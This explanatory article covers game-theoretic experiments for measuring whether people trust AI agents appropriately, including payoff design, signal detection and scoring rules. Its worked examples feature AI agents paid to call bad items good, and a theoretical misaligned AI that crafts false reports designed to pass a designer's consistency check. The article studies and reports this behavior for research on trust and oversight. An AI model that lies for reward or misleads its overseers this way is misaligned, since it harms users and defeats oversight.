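# Games with hidden information and point payoffs for measuring whether people trust AI agents appropriately

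## What appropriate trust means and why researchers use games to measure it

A person trusts an AI system appropriately when their expectations of it match how it behaves. Researchers can measure this match with a game in which the person plays for points with an AI agent that knows something they don't and may say something false about it. The person's choices show whether their trust matches the agent's behavior. The ideas behind these games come from game theory and older research on autopilots and factory controls.

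In one round of a simple version, an item is either good or bad, and only the agent can see which. The agent tells the person that the item is good, and the person decides whether to buy it. The person gains points for buying a good item and loses points for buying a bad one. The agent gains points whenever the person buys, even if the item is bad.

The agent is the AI system that holds the information and makes the claim. It may be a fixed script that follows the experimenter's rule or a language model that composes its own words. The item's quality is the agent's private information because the person cannot see it when choosing. The payoffs are the points each side receives for each combination of facts and choices. Game theorists call the agent the sender and the person the receiver. They call the message cheap talk because sending it takes no points from the agent and the receiver cannot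 verify it before acting. The rules let the agent call a bad item good, and the payoffs reward it for doing so.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the receiver's expectation, before buying, that the claim is true. Reliance is the observable act of following the claim, which here means buying and in other games means delegating a task or staking points on the agent. Trustworthiness is how often the agent's claims are true, or how often it does what it says, under the incentives it faces.

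Whether a receiver acts on an agent's claim depends on the payoffs as well as on whether they believe it. A receiver who thinks the agent is probably lying may still buy if a good item earns ten points and a bad one loses one, while a receiver who thinks it is probably honest may decline if a bad item would wipe out their score. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap between belief and action in Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 study of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. According to the review, information about the system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

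False claims also differ in their cause. A lie is a claim that its maker internally represents as false and makes in order to be believed. An honest error is a false claim whose maker had no information that it was false. Suppose an agent sees a bad item through a faulty sensor, reads "good" and says so. A receiver who buys the item on that advice loses as many points as if the agent had seen the flaw and hidden it, but the receiver should expect different behavior from the two agents in the next round. The honest agent's errors occur whether or not a sale earns it points, while the lying agent's false claims occur mostly when they earn it points. A better sensor would fix only the honest agent's errors.

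When an agent follows a script, the experimenter knows whether a false claim the receiver heard was a deception or a mistake. It is a stretch to say that the script itself represents anything as false, and any intention to deceive is the experimenter's. When the agent is a language model, telling the two apart needs a separate test, because the model may have had the right information and garbled it.

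Trust is appropriate when a person's belief about an agent's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, a condition that Mehrotra and colleagues write as an equation. Trust calibration is the closeness of that match. A receiver's feelings are therefore not enough to judge whether their trust was appropriate. Suppose two receivers both rate their agent six out of seven for trustworthiness, but one agent's claims are true 95% of the time and the other's are true half the time. If the receivers mean the same thing by a six, at least one of them is wrong, and we need the agents' records to tell which.

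The equation does not provide a way to judge a single choice. Suppose an agent tells the truth for twenty rounds and lies in the next, and the receiver buys. Judged by the outcome, the receiver trusted too much, but they did nothing wrong given what they could have known. Judging by what they could have known is fairer, so overtrust in these games means relying on the agent when the available evidence and the payoffs favour refusing, and undertrust means refusing when they favour relying. Applying these definitions requires a benchmark receiver, a calculated ideal player who uses exactly the information the person had and maximises expected points.

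### From autopilots to AI advice

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, trace the idea of calibration to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must learn to match trust to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. Later researchers built on Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. Lee and See were concerned about accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They were also concerned about people who trusted automation too little, such as the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

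Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. This is broader than an expectation about claims, but their distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour still applies. Other factors also affect reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. Lee and See defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities, and resolution as how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If someone's trust rises only slightly while a system goes from poor to excellent, it has low resolution, even if it roughly matches the system's capability at one point.

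Lee and See's review also briefly covers dishonesty. People base trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Lee and See included the trustee's motives under purpose, including any motive to lie, an idea they took from work on persuasion published in 1953. They pointed out that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. That treatment was reasonable for an autopilot, but it fits less well for a language model whose instructions reward it for a sale.

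Later definitions focus on behavior rather than attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed that people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly. To measure this, researchers have a person answer a question alone, show them the AI's answer, and let them revise. They then calculate how often people switched when they started wrong and the AI was right, and how often people kept their answer when they started right and the AI was wrong.

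*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measure, ten used an older count in which any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance, and two looked at how strongly the technology sways people, for good or ill. The first two measures differ when a person gets a question wrong alone, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. The older count treats this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' measure sensibly leaves it out because the advice changed nothing.

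Neither measure fits the buying game well. The receiver in that game has no first answer of their own and can only guess from the base rate, which is the share of items that are good or of claims that are true. Both measures also count all wrong advice the same way, whatever produced it.

### Judging the agent and judging the claim

Researchers often treat two abilities a receiver might have as one. The first is knowing how far to trust this kind of agent, given what it stands to gain. The second is telling its true claims from its false ones, which psychologists call discrimination.

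Suppose an agent calls an item good in 100 rounds, 60 of those claims are true, and buying a good item gains as many points as buying a bad one loses. A receiver who knows the 60% figure but cannot tell which claims are true should buy every time, and will choose correctly in 60 rounds. Buying in 60 rounds picked at random does worse, with about 52 correct choices, although it looks more discerning. Only a receiver who can spot something different about the false claims gains by being selective. Cancro and colleagues similarly point out that knowing a system is right 99% of the time does not help a person decide whether the current case is the one in 100 it gets wrong.

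*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. The method counts how often a person follows the AI when they disagree with it. It then considers an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often in those cases, but picks the best occasions to do so. If this constrained ideal scores well below an unconstrained one, the person relied on the AI too much or too little overall. If the person scores well below the constrained ideal, they followed the AI on the wrong occasions.

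The method changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have recovered hardly any of that loss.

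A second reanalysis looked at an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was so much better at this than people that even a perfect combination of human and AI judgement barely beat following the AI every time. A game has the same problem if its agent is nearly always truthful, because always buying is then close to the best play and the receiver's score shows almost nothing about whether they can catch a lie.

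Another problem with counting caught lies is that a receiver who declines every offer, perhaps out of general pessimism about AI, catches all of them. Researchers must therefore correct for acceptance bias, the overall tendency to accept or reject claims whether true or false, before they can credit a receiver with discrimination. To make this correction, they need a game that includes both true and false claims.

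The form of the message also limits what a game can test. If the agent sends the same short sentence whether the item is good or bad, the receiver cannot tell from the message whether it is true, and can judge the agent only by its incentives and record. Such games can be excellent tests of whether people understand an agent's motives, but they cannot test whether people can detect lies. If the agent writes freely, answers questions or faces different incentives from round to round, the receiver has evidence that can help distinguish true claims from false ones.

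### What a game adds to a questionnaire, and what it costs

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% used only self-reports, about 26% used only behaviour and about 20% used both; the rest ran no such study. Questionnaires have an advantage because trust is a belief, and behaviour has other causes. But a score on a rating scale is hard to compare with how often an agent's claims are true. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since a person can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

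In a game, the experimenter knows whether each item was good and can check every claim afterwards. The participant's choice also has consequences. Mehrotra and colleagues regard risk as essential to trust, and doubt that participants who face no consequences have shown any trust at all. About 78% of the user studies they reviewed included some risk, most often points that participants could win or lose.

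Good experiments on AI advice already have both of these features. A game adds a known incentive. The experimenter can reward the agent for sales in one condition and for accuracy in another, keep everything else the same, and see whether receivers become more careful. This comes close to testing what Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. A receiver who buys equally often from both agents may trust one of them the right amount, but only by chance.

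Game theory ordinarily assumes that every player has beliefs and desires, but Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that this assumption cannot simply be extended to AI. Points mean nothing to a script, and to a language model they are a line in its instructions, which it may or may not act on. Researchers therefore cannot infer an agent's trustworthiness from its payoffs alone and have to measure it by counting what the agent actually did.

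This control makes games unlike the settings in which people usually meet AI agents. Outside a game, people are trying to get something else done, with no table of payoffs and no warning that the agent might deceive them. A player who has read the rules of a lying game is already on guard, and may catch lies they would miss from a shopping assistant. The participants are also seldom the people whose trust matters most. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, and that seven used a simulated AI.

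Trust can also depend on what players believe about the other side. In a study that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to another operator, who was really the same controller. How trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared influenced their decisions to delegate to the supposed human, but not to the machine. A player's trust in something labelled an AI agent may likewise depend on the label as well as on what the agent does. Lee and See also thought that people form much of their trust through long experience and what others tell them. Players get little of either in twenty rounds with a stranger for points. Lee and See advised care in applying laboratory results to working life.

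## How to set the points: a worked example

To judge whether a receiver trusted the agent too much in the buying game, we first need to set the points and probabilities. Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad. The receiver gains 10 points for buying a good item, loses 15 for buying a bad one and gets nothing for passing. In each round the software draws a new agent from a large pool. Honest agents see the item and report it truthfully. The rest, a share q of the pool, always say "good" and earn 5 points whenever the receiver buys. The receiver knows these rules and the value of q, but not which kind of agent is talking. No agent plays a second round, so none has a reputation to protect.

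Take q = 0.4 and imagine 1,000 rounds. About 500 items are good, and every agent calls them good. Of the 500 bad items, honest agents see 300 and call them bad, while paid agents see 200 and call them good. The receiver hears "good" 700 times, and the claim is true 500 times, or 71.4%. For any q, the same count gives:

P(good given "good") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

Whether 71.4% is high enough to justify buying depends on the points. If the item has a chance p of being good, buying it is worth 10p − 15(1 − p) points on average, or 25p − 15. Passing is worth zero, so buying is better when p is above 0.6. Setting 1/(1 + q) equal to 0.6 gives q = 2/3, so a receiver who hears "good" should buy if fewer than two-thirds of the agents are paid and pass if more are.

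At q = 0.4, buying on a "good" claim gains 2.86 points on average. At q = 0.8, the claim is true 55.6% of the time and buying loses 1.11 points on average. A receiver who buys in the second case is overtrusting, even though the agent's claim is more likely true than false. Only honest agents make a "bad" claim, so the receiver should always pass after one.

Under these rules, the benchmark receiver for this game buys on every "good" claim when q is below 2/3 and never buys otherwise. Below that threshold, it averages 5 − 7.5q points a round, including the rounds in which it hears "bad". Its average is 2 points at q = 0.4 and zero at q = 0.8, where it never buys.

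The base rate of good items matters as much as the share of honest agents. If 80% of items are good and q is still 0.8, a "good" claim is true 83.3% of the time and buying gains 5.83 points on average. Refusing to buy would then be undertrust, even though the agents are the same. But this version would test trust poorly, because a receiver who ignored the agent should also buy. When half the items are good, buying without advice loses 2.5 points on average, so a sensible receiver buys only if the agent's claim has made them more confident that the item is good.

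### Why the paid agent always says "good"

The benchmark assumes that paid agents call every bad item good, and no other strategy would earn them more. If receivers buy on "good" and pass on "bad", saying "good" earns the agent 5 points and saying "bad" earns it nothing, whatever the item is like. (The same is true for an agent paid for each task that a person hands over to it.) At q = 0.8 receivers should never buy, so both messages earn nothing and the agent still can't gain by changing its strategy. Game theorists call the agent's strategy a best reply to the receiver's. The benchmark receiver's strategy is also a best reply to the agents', so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Other equilibria exist. For instance, when nobody buys, a paid agent could say anything.

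Other payoffs give the sender reasons to mix lies with truth. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, analysed a game in which a sender sees the roll of a die and reports a number, and the receiver then guesses the roll. In their terms, a "black lie" helps the sender and hurts the receiver if believed, as calling a bad item good does in the buying game. In the die game with black lies, the sender gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong, so senders would lie to receivers who believed every report and tell the truth to receivers who believed none. In the only equilibrium, senders tell the truth one time in six and receivers believe them one time in six, which makes the report no more informative than a random number. The paid agent in the buying game gains from a purchase rather than from a mistake, so it never gains by saying "bad".

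Players may not reach an equilibrium. Capraro and colleagues simulated populations of players who tended to copy higher scorers. With black lies, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them, but the shares depended on the payoffs and did not settle at the equilibrium. The simulation involved no people or AI agents, so it is only a reason for caution about using equilibrium play as the benchmark.

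The warning matters more when the paid agent is a language model, which may tell the truth despite its payoff. Suppose paid agents lie about only half of the bad items they see. A "good" claim is then true with probability 1/(1 + 0.5q), which is again 71.4% at q = 0.8. Buying is now correct, but a researcher who assumed that paid agents always lie would record it as overtrust.

### Points lost against the benchmark

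A count of wrong choices treats every error alike, but some errors lose almost no points. At q = 0.65, a "good" claim is true 60.6% of the time and buying is worth 0.15 points. The benchmark receiver buys, so a person who passes has technically undertrusted the agent, but the loss is too small to read much into. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring errors in lost points for this reason. In their extreme case, neither the person nor the AI knows anything about the answer. Following the AI never, always or half the time then earns the same score, but a comparison of how often people relied on it would still find large errors.

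Even the 1.11-point loss at q = 0.8 is a weak deterrent. Over 20 rounds, a receiver who buys on every "good" claim loses 20 points on average compared with passing, but the standard deviation is about 53 points, so many such receivers will finish ahead and see nothing wrong with what they did. Receivers might also buy out of boredom or curiosity. If doing so costs them a fraction of a penny, the purchase is weak evidence of what they believed.

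The payoffs in this example also penalize undertrust more than overtrust. Overtrust loses a player at most 2.5 points per claim, the average loss from buying when every agent is paid. Undertrust can forgo up to 10, because a "good" claim from a wholly honest pool is certain to be true. An experimenter who cares most about overtrust could raise the loss for a bad item to 30 points. The buying threshold then rises to 0.75, buying stops being worthwhile above q = 1/3, and buying at q = 0.8 loses an average of 7.78 points per claim. Scoring each choice by its average value rather than by how the item turned out also helps, because it removes most of the luck.

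Guo and colleagues express losses as a share of what the available information is worth. That value is the benchmark score minus the score of an ideal player who has to make the same choice every time. At q = 0.4, the benchmark receiver averages 2 points a round and the best fixed choice, never buying, averages zero, so the agents' claims are worth 2 points a round. Someone who turns down half of the "good" claims loses half of that value. At q = 0.8, both scores are zero, so the share is undefined. That version of the game can test whether people refuse, but not whether they gain anything from the agent.

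### Adding free chat

The receiver can now question the agent before deciding. The agent may hesitate, contradict itself or give details that fit a good item better than a bad one.

Take two receivers, Ana and Ben. Ana accepts 80% of true "good" claims and 60% of false ones. Ben accepts 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Signal detection theory, which began as an account of how observers pick out faint signals from noise, separates their ability to tell claims apart from their readiness to accept them. The share of true claims that a receiver accepts is the hit rate, H, and the share of false claims accepted is the false-alarm rate, FA. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

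d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. In the theory, each conversation leaves the receiver with some evidence that the claim is true, and the receiver buys when that evidence passes a cut-off. True claims produce more evidence on average than false ones, but the bell curves for the two overlap. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, which measures discrimination. The criterion, c, measures acceptance bias and is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centres. It is negative when the receiver accepts readily and positive when they hold back.

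Ana's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and her c is about −0.55. Ben's d′ is also about 0.59, but his c is +0.55. They are equally good at spotting lies, but Ana is more willing to buy.

Suppose Ana and Ben each hear 200 claims that an item is good, and half of the claims are true, as in the original game when every agent is paid. Ana buys 80 good items and 60 bad ones, so she scores 800 − 900 = −100 points. Ben buys 40 good items and 20 bad ones, so he scores 400 − 300 = +100 points. Both make the right choice 60% of the time, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

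Now suppose that 80% of the claims are true, as they would be with q = 0.25. Ana buys 128 good items and 24 bad ones and scores +920. Ben buys 64 good and 8 bad and scores +520. Both treat true and false claims as they did before, but Ben is now the one losing points through his bias.

| Receiver | Points if half of 200 claims are true | Points if 80% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
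| Buys everything | −500 | +1,000 |
| Ana (c = −0.55) | −100 | +920 |
| Ben (c = +0.55) | +100 | +520 |
| Same d′, best possible cut-off | +102 | +1,011 |
| Never wrong | +1,000 | +1,600 |

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that a researcher needs the base rate, d′ and the ratio of costs to benefits to calculate the best cut-off. In this game, the receiver should buy when the odds that the claim is true are better than 1.5 to 1, because a bad item loses 1.5 times as many points as a good one gains. If half of all claims are true, the receiver should buy only when the conversation is at least 1.5 times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, which puts the best criterion at +0.69. If 80% are true, the odds start at 4 to 1, so the receiver should pass only when the conversation points strongly towards a lie, and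 the best criterion is −1.67.

When half the claims are true, Ben scores within 2 points of the best he could get with his ability to tell true claims from false ones. His problem there is discrimination, so telling him to be more careful would not help. When 80% are true, he loses 491 points by buying too few. Ana's result in that condition is less impressive than it looks, because she would have scored 80 points more by buying everything. Even with the best cut-off, someone who detects lies as well as she does would beat buying everything by only 11 points.

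Free chat makes the benchmark receiver harder to define. An ideal player would use everything in the conversation, but nobody knows how to calculate what that player would infer from cues such as hesitation. Researchers can still calculate the best score for a player who ignores the chat, or for one with the receiver's own d′.

Language models can also be about equally accurate at deciding when to act but differ in how readily they act. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases where the model should call the tool and cases where it shouldn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The test didn't involve people or lying.

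Dong and colleagues also warn that the criterion depends on the mix of examples in a test. A criterion of zero marks the midpoint between the true and false claims in one game. If a second game has more convincing liars, the midpoint moves, and a criterion of +0.55 there may reflect a different level of caution from Ben's. Comparing conditions within one game is safer. The estimates are also noisy. With 100 true and 100 false claims, Ana's d′ has a standard error of about 0.19. With ten of each, the standard error is about 0.6, as large as d′ itself, so a 20-round game can measure discrimination only for groups of players.

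Real advice-takers look more like Ben. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They counted following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. This caution made people miss a lot of correct advice, because the AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements. Berger and colleagues show that the best bias depends on who is more accurate. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is better than the person, and can hurt when the person is better. None of these systems was trying to mislead anyone,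 and people might be more or less stubborn with an agent that had a motive to do so.

### Paying people for what they believe

A purchase shows only that the receiver thinks the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. Someone who is 61% sure buys, and so does someone who is certain. The experimenter can learn more by asking for the receiver's belief as a percentage and paying for its accuracy with a scoring rule, which sets a payment for each combination of report and outcome. A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

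The quadratic scoring rule is the most common. If a receiver reports a probability r that the claim is true, they earn 100[1 − (1 − r)²] points if it is true and 100[1 − r²] if it is false. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the case of someone whose belief is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 earns 93.75 points if the claim is true and 43.75 if it is false, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way. In general, reporting r instead of a true belief p lowers the average score by 100(r − p)² points. This loss is positive unless r = p, so honest reporting earns the most on average. However, a report that is ten percentage points off loses only one point on average.

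The rule works as intended only for people who care about their average payment and not about risk. A cautious person may prefer the certain 75 to a gamble that could leave them with 43.75. Liu and Saona note earlier work showing that risk-averse people tend to shift their reports towards 0.5. In a trust game, a receiver who does this looks moderate and sceptical but may just dislike gambling. The same caution can make someone pass at q = 0.4 even if they understand the odds.

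If researchers know how a person values money, they can alter the payments so that honesty is best again, or correct the reports afterwards, but they seldom know this about their participants. A more practical remedy is to have each point add one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the buying game, a receiver could start with 50 points, finish with 60, 35 or 50, and then have that percentage chance of winning $10. The only outcomes are now winning and not winning, so even a cautious person does best by collecting as many points as possible.

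*The Fake News Effect* (2020), an experiment on political beliefs, paid its participants this way. The method doesn't assume that people are neutral about risk, but it does assume that they treat probabilities evenly, so that raising their chance of winning the prize from 10% to 20% is worth as much to them as raising it from 80% to 90%. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that economists still argue about whether the method is worth this extra assumption, and favours using it. The method also assumes that the prize is worth the same to the person whether the claim turns out true or false.

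### Rounds, checks and what to say about q

Paying for every round can make a receiver's choices depend on their running total as well as on the agent. A receiver who is ahead may start passing to protect their lead, and one who is behind may gamble to catch up. If the game pays for both purchases and belief reports, a receiver who has bought an item can also hedge by reporting less confidence than they feel, which earns them more if the item turns out to be bad. Both effects make choices and reports less accurate measures of what receivers believe.

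The usual way to stop players from balancing one choice against another is to draw one choice at random when the game ends and pay only for that one. This also makes each choice matter less. In a game with 40 choices that could be paid, the 2.86 points that a receiver gives up by wrongly passing become an expected loss of about 0.07 points before the draw.

Players must also understand the rules. Before the first round, the experimenter can ask what the receiver earns for buying a bad item and what a paid agent earns from the same sale. The questions should cover only the rules, because asking "what does it mean if a paid agent says the item is good?" would teach players the reasoning the game is supposed to test. Removing players who answer incorrectly leaves a more careful group than the general public.

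The hardest decision is what to tell players about q, the share of agents that are paid. If players know that 80% of agents are paid, the benchmark is exact and buying is a mistake. If they hear only that some agents are paid, a receiver who guesses 30% is right to buy given that guess, but the guess itself is wrong. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish misjudging how often an AI is right from failing to act on a correct judgment. An experimenter who wants to keep q hidden should therefore ask each player to estimate it.

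Telling players q gives the cleaner test, and I would expect its main weakness to be that it turns trust into arithmetic. 

A good compromise is to tell one group that q is 0.4, tell another that it is 0.8, tell a third group nothing, and compare how often each buys. The first two groups show whether people can use the figure, and the third shows what they assume without it.

### An experiment that paid people to rate truthfulness

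*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) used most of these methods. All the senders and receivers were people, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to incentives, not about AI. Thaler recruited 750 American social media users, half Democrats and half Republicans (including those who leaned towards either party), and made half of them senders. Senders learned the answer to a factual question, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher rate of violent crime than citizens, and chose whether to send a true or a false message. Receivers rated the chance that each possible message was true.

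Receivers earned points under the quadratic rule, and one randomly drawn response set each participant's chance of a larger bonus. Receivers had a table of the points for each rating, and the instructions told them that honest ratings would earn the most. Everyone practised both roles before learning which they would play. Thaler excluded 13 people who failed an attention check, which tests whether someone is reading but not whether they understand the game.

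Some senders earned points equal to the receiver's rating of their message, while others earned nothing. Receivers knew which kind they faced. The paid senders were 7.3 percentage points less truthful, mostly because they told receivers what suited the receivers' politics. But receivers rated them 0.3 points more truthful, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The result shows that receivers failed to respond to the incentive, not that they trusted too much. They rated messages that favoured their party 60.3% likely to be true and messages against it 48.8%, while paid senders told the truth about 70% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable, because receivers also rated the message their sender did not choose. The receivers' mistake is understandable, because Thaler paid senders to be believed, and it's natural to assume that the way to be believed is to tell the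 truth. The game even has an equilibrium in which every sender tells the truth. By contrast, the motive of an agent that earns points for every sale is much easier to see.

The stakes were also tiny. Only ten of the 750 participants received a bonus of either $10 or $100. A receiver who believed a message was 75% likely to be true but rated it at 50% gave up about 7.5 cents on average, even if that response was certain to be the one that counted. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because receivers did use other information about the sender. They rated political messages from senders in their own party 6 percentage points more likely to be true.

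### When the agent's alignment is unknown

A receiver who doesn't know q needs only their average guess of it to decide whether to buy in the buying game. This is because buying on every "good" claim earns 5 − 7.5q points a round, which falls in a straight line as q rises. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 should act as if it were 0.6, and buy.

Uncertainty about what the other agents want matters more. The paid agent wants a sale and doesn't care what the receiver loses. Suppose instead that the dishonest agents want the receiver to lose points. They will still call bad items good, but they will also call good items bad. A "good" claim is then true with probability 1 − q, so the receiver should stop buying once q passes 0.4 rather than 2/3. At q = 0.5, the receiver should buy an item called good only if the dishonest agents want sales.

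The receiver may also be unsure what the agent knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) sets aside differences in values and examines when a person who is uncertain of an AI's beliefs should delegate to it because those beliefs are more accurate. In the buying game, if an honest agent misreads 28.6% of items, 71.4% of its "good" claims are true, the same share as in a pool with 40% paid agents. The receiver should buy in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from a purchase whether the receiver feared a lie or an honest error.

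*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) asks how much influence to give an AI that might be misaligned. The paper is purely theoretical. In its example, a designer knows that a treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without further information, the designer should treat nobody. The designer can give the AI an additional patient attribute and ask how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI wants the designer to do as badly as possible, but its report has to agree with the known figure of 40%, or the designer would catch it.

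Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly those who need treatment. If the AI is aligned, the designer treats that group and earns 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

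The designer can limit the possible loss by using an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. The AI cannot then claim that most of the remaining patients need treatment, because the 40% of all patients who need it would make up less than half of that group. It can influence decisions only for the small group, so the designer gains or loses at most about 0.2 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang call this a hedge point. It lies between the trust point, which uses the wider attribute, and the distrust point, where the designer tells the AI nothing.

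The best choice depends on α, the weight the designer puts on the worst case, which can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. In this example, the designer should trust the AI fully when α is below 1/3, hedge when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and exclude the AI when it is above 1/2. When fewer than one-third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the misaligned AI has less room to lie, and the designer should switch directly from full trust to excluding the AI at α = 1/2.

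Partial reliance can therefore be the best response to an agent of unknown alignment, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. It helps in the treatment problem because a wider attribute gives a misaligned AI more ways to lie. The buying game lacks this feature. Each extra "good" claim that a receiver acts on has the same average value as the last. A receiver who buys half the time therefore always earns fewer points on average than they could, unless q is exactly 2/3 or the chat has given them a reason to choose which claims to act on.

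## A repeated game with truthful machines and human liars

A receiver who meets the same agent many times can judge it by its record. This gives a dishonest agent a reason to tell the truth at first, then lie once the receiver trusts it and more points are at stake. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested how often people use this tactic and how often it works. The experiment builds on research on simpler games, in which a sender makes only one claim.

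### One claim and one choice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard theory of such games. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The sender sees the number and sends a message, and the receiver then guesses the quality. The receiver wants the guess to be right, but the sender wants it to be 10 too high.

If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would add 10 to each one, so exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium. The sender can still credibly say whether the quality is above or below 30. The receiver then guesses 65 after "above 30" and 15 after "below 30". A sender who sees exactly 30 would like a guess of 40, which is halfway between the two, so both messages are equally good. At any other number, the sender prefers the true message.

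Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model has this form: the sender reveals only the range that contains the number. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found mistakes in one proof but confirmed the theorem.) The sender can reveal more when the two sides want similar things. In this example, three ranges are possible if the sender wants the guess to be only 5 too high. If the sender wants it to be 25 too high, the receiver learns nothing from any message.

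According to Ettinger and Jehiel, earlier experiments found that senders reveal more than this theory predicts and suggested that receivers believe more than they should. In the best-known study of senders, Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), the sender knew what two options, A and B, would pay each player, and told the receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who knew none of the payments, then chose an option. B always paid the sender more and the receiver less than A did. A sender who cared only about money and expected to be believed would always recommend B.

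*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) reports that 36% of senders lied when a successful lie would gain them $1 and cost the receiver $1. Only 17% lied when it would gain them $1 and cost the receiver $10, and 52% lied when it would gain them $10 and cost the receiver $10.

These senders might simply have cared about the receiver's money. To test this, Gneezy had other participants choose between A and B without sending a message. He implemented their choice 80% of the time, because receivers had followed about 80% of messages. In the three versions, 66%, 42% and 91% chose B. Evidently, many people who would take the extra money openly would not lie to get it.

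Battigalli and colleagues attribute the differences between the three versions to guilt, which in their theory grows with the gap between what the receiver gets and what the sender thinks the receiver expected. The theory also explains why poker players are happy to lie about their last hand, because nobody expects the truth. But they accept that some people also dislike lying for its own sake, which helps explain why fewer people lied for B than chose it directly.

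Receivers followed about 80% of messages, but this is weaker evidence that people are too trusting. Receivers had no way of knowing that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. About 65% of the messages were true, averaged over the three versions, so following them was the better choice.

### Telling the truth in order to deceive

A true message can also be an attempt to deceive. *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007) repeated Gneezy's experiment in Germany with 285 pairs of players and asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Nearly all the liars expected the receiver to believe them. But many senders who truthfully recommended A expected the receiver to distrust them and choose B. Sutter calls these senders "sophisticated truth-tellers".

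| Sender's gain and receiver's loss under B | Lied (Gneezy) | Lied (Sutter) | Told the truth but expected B (Sutter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| 1 and 10 | 17% | 35% | 28% |
| 10 and 10 | 52% | 59% | 32% |

When senders stood to gain €10, about four-fifths of the true messages came from people who expected the receiver to choose B. That does not prove they wanted to deceive anyone, because some people might refuse to lie on principle, whatever they expect the receiver to do.

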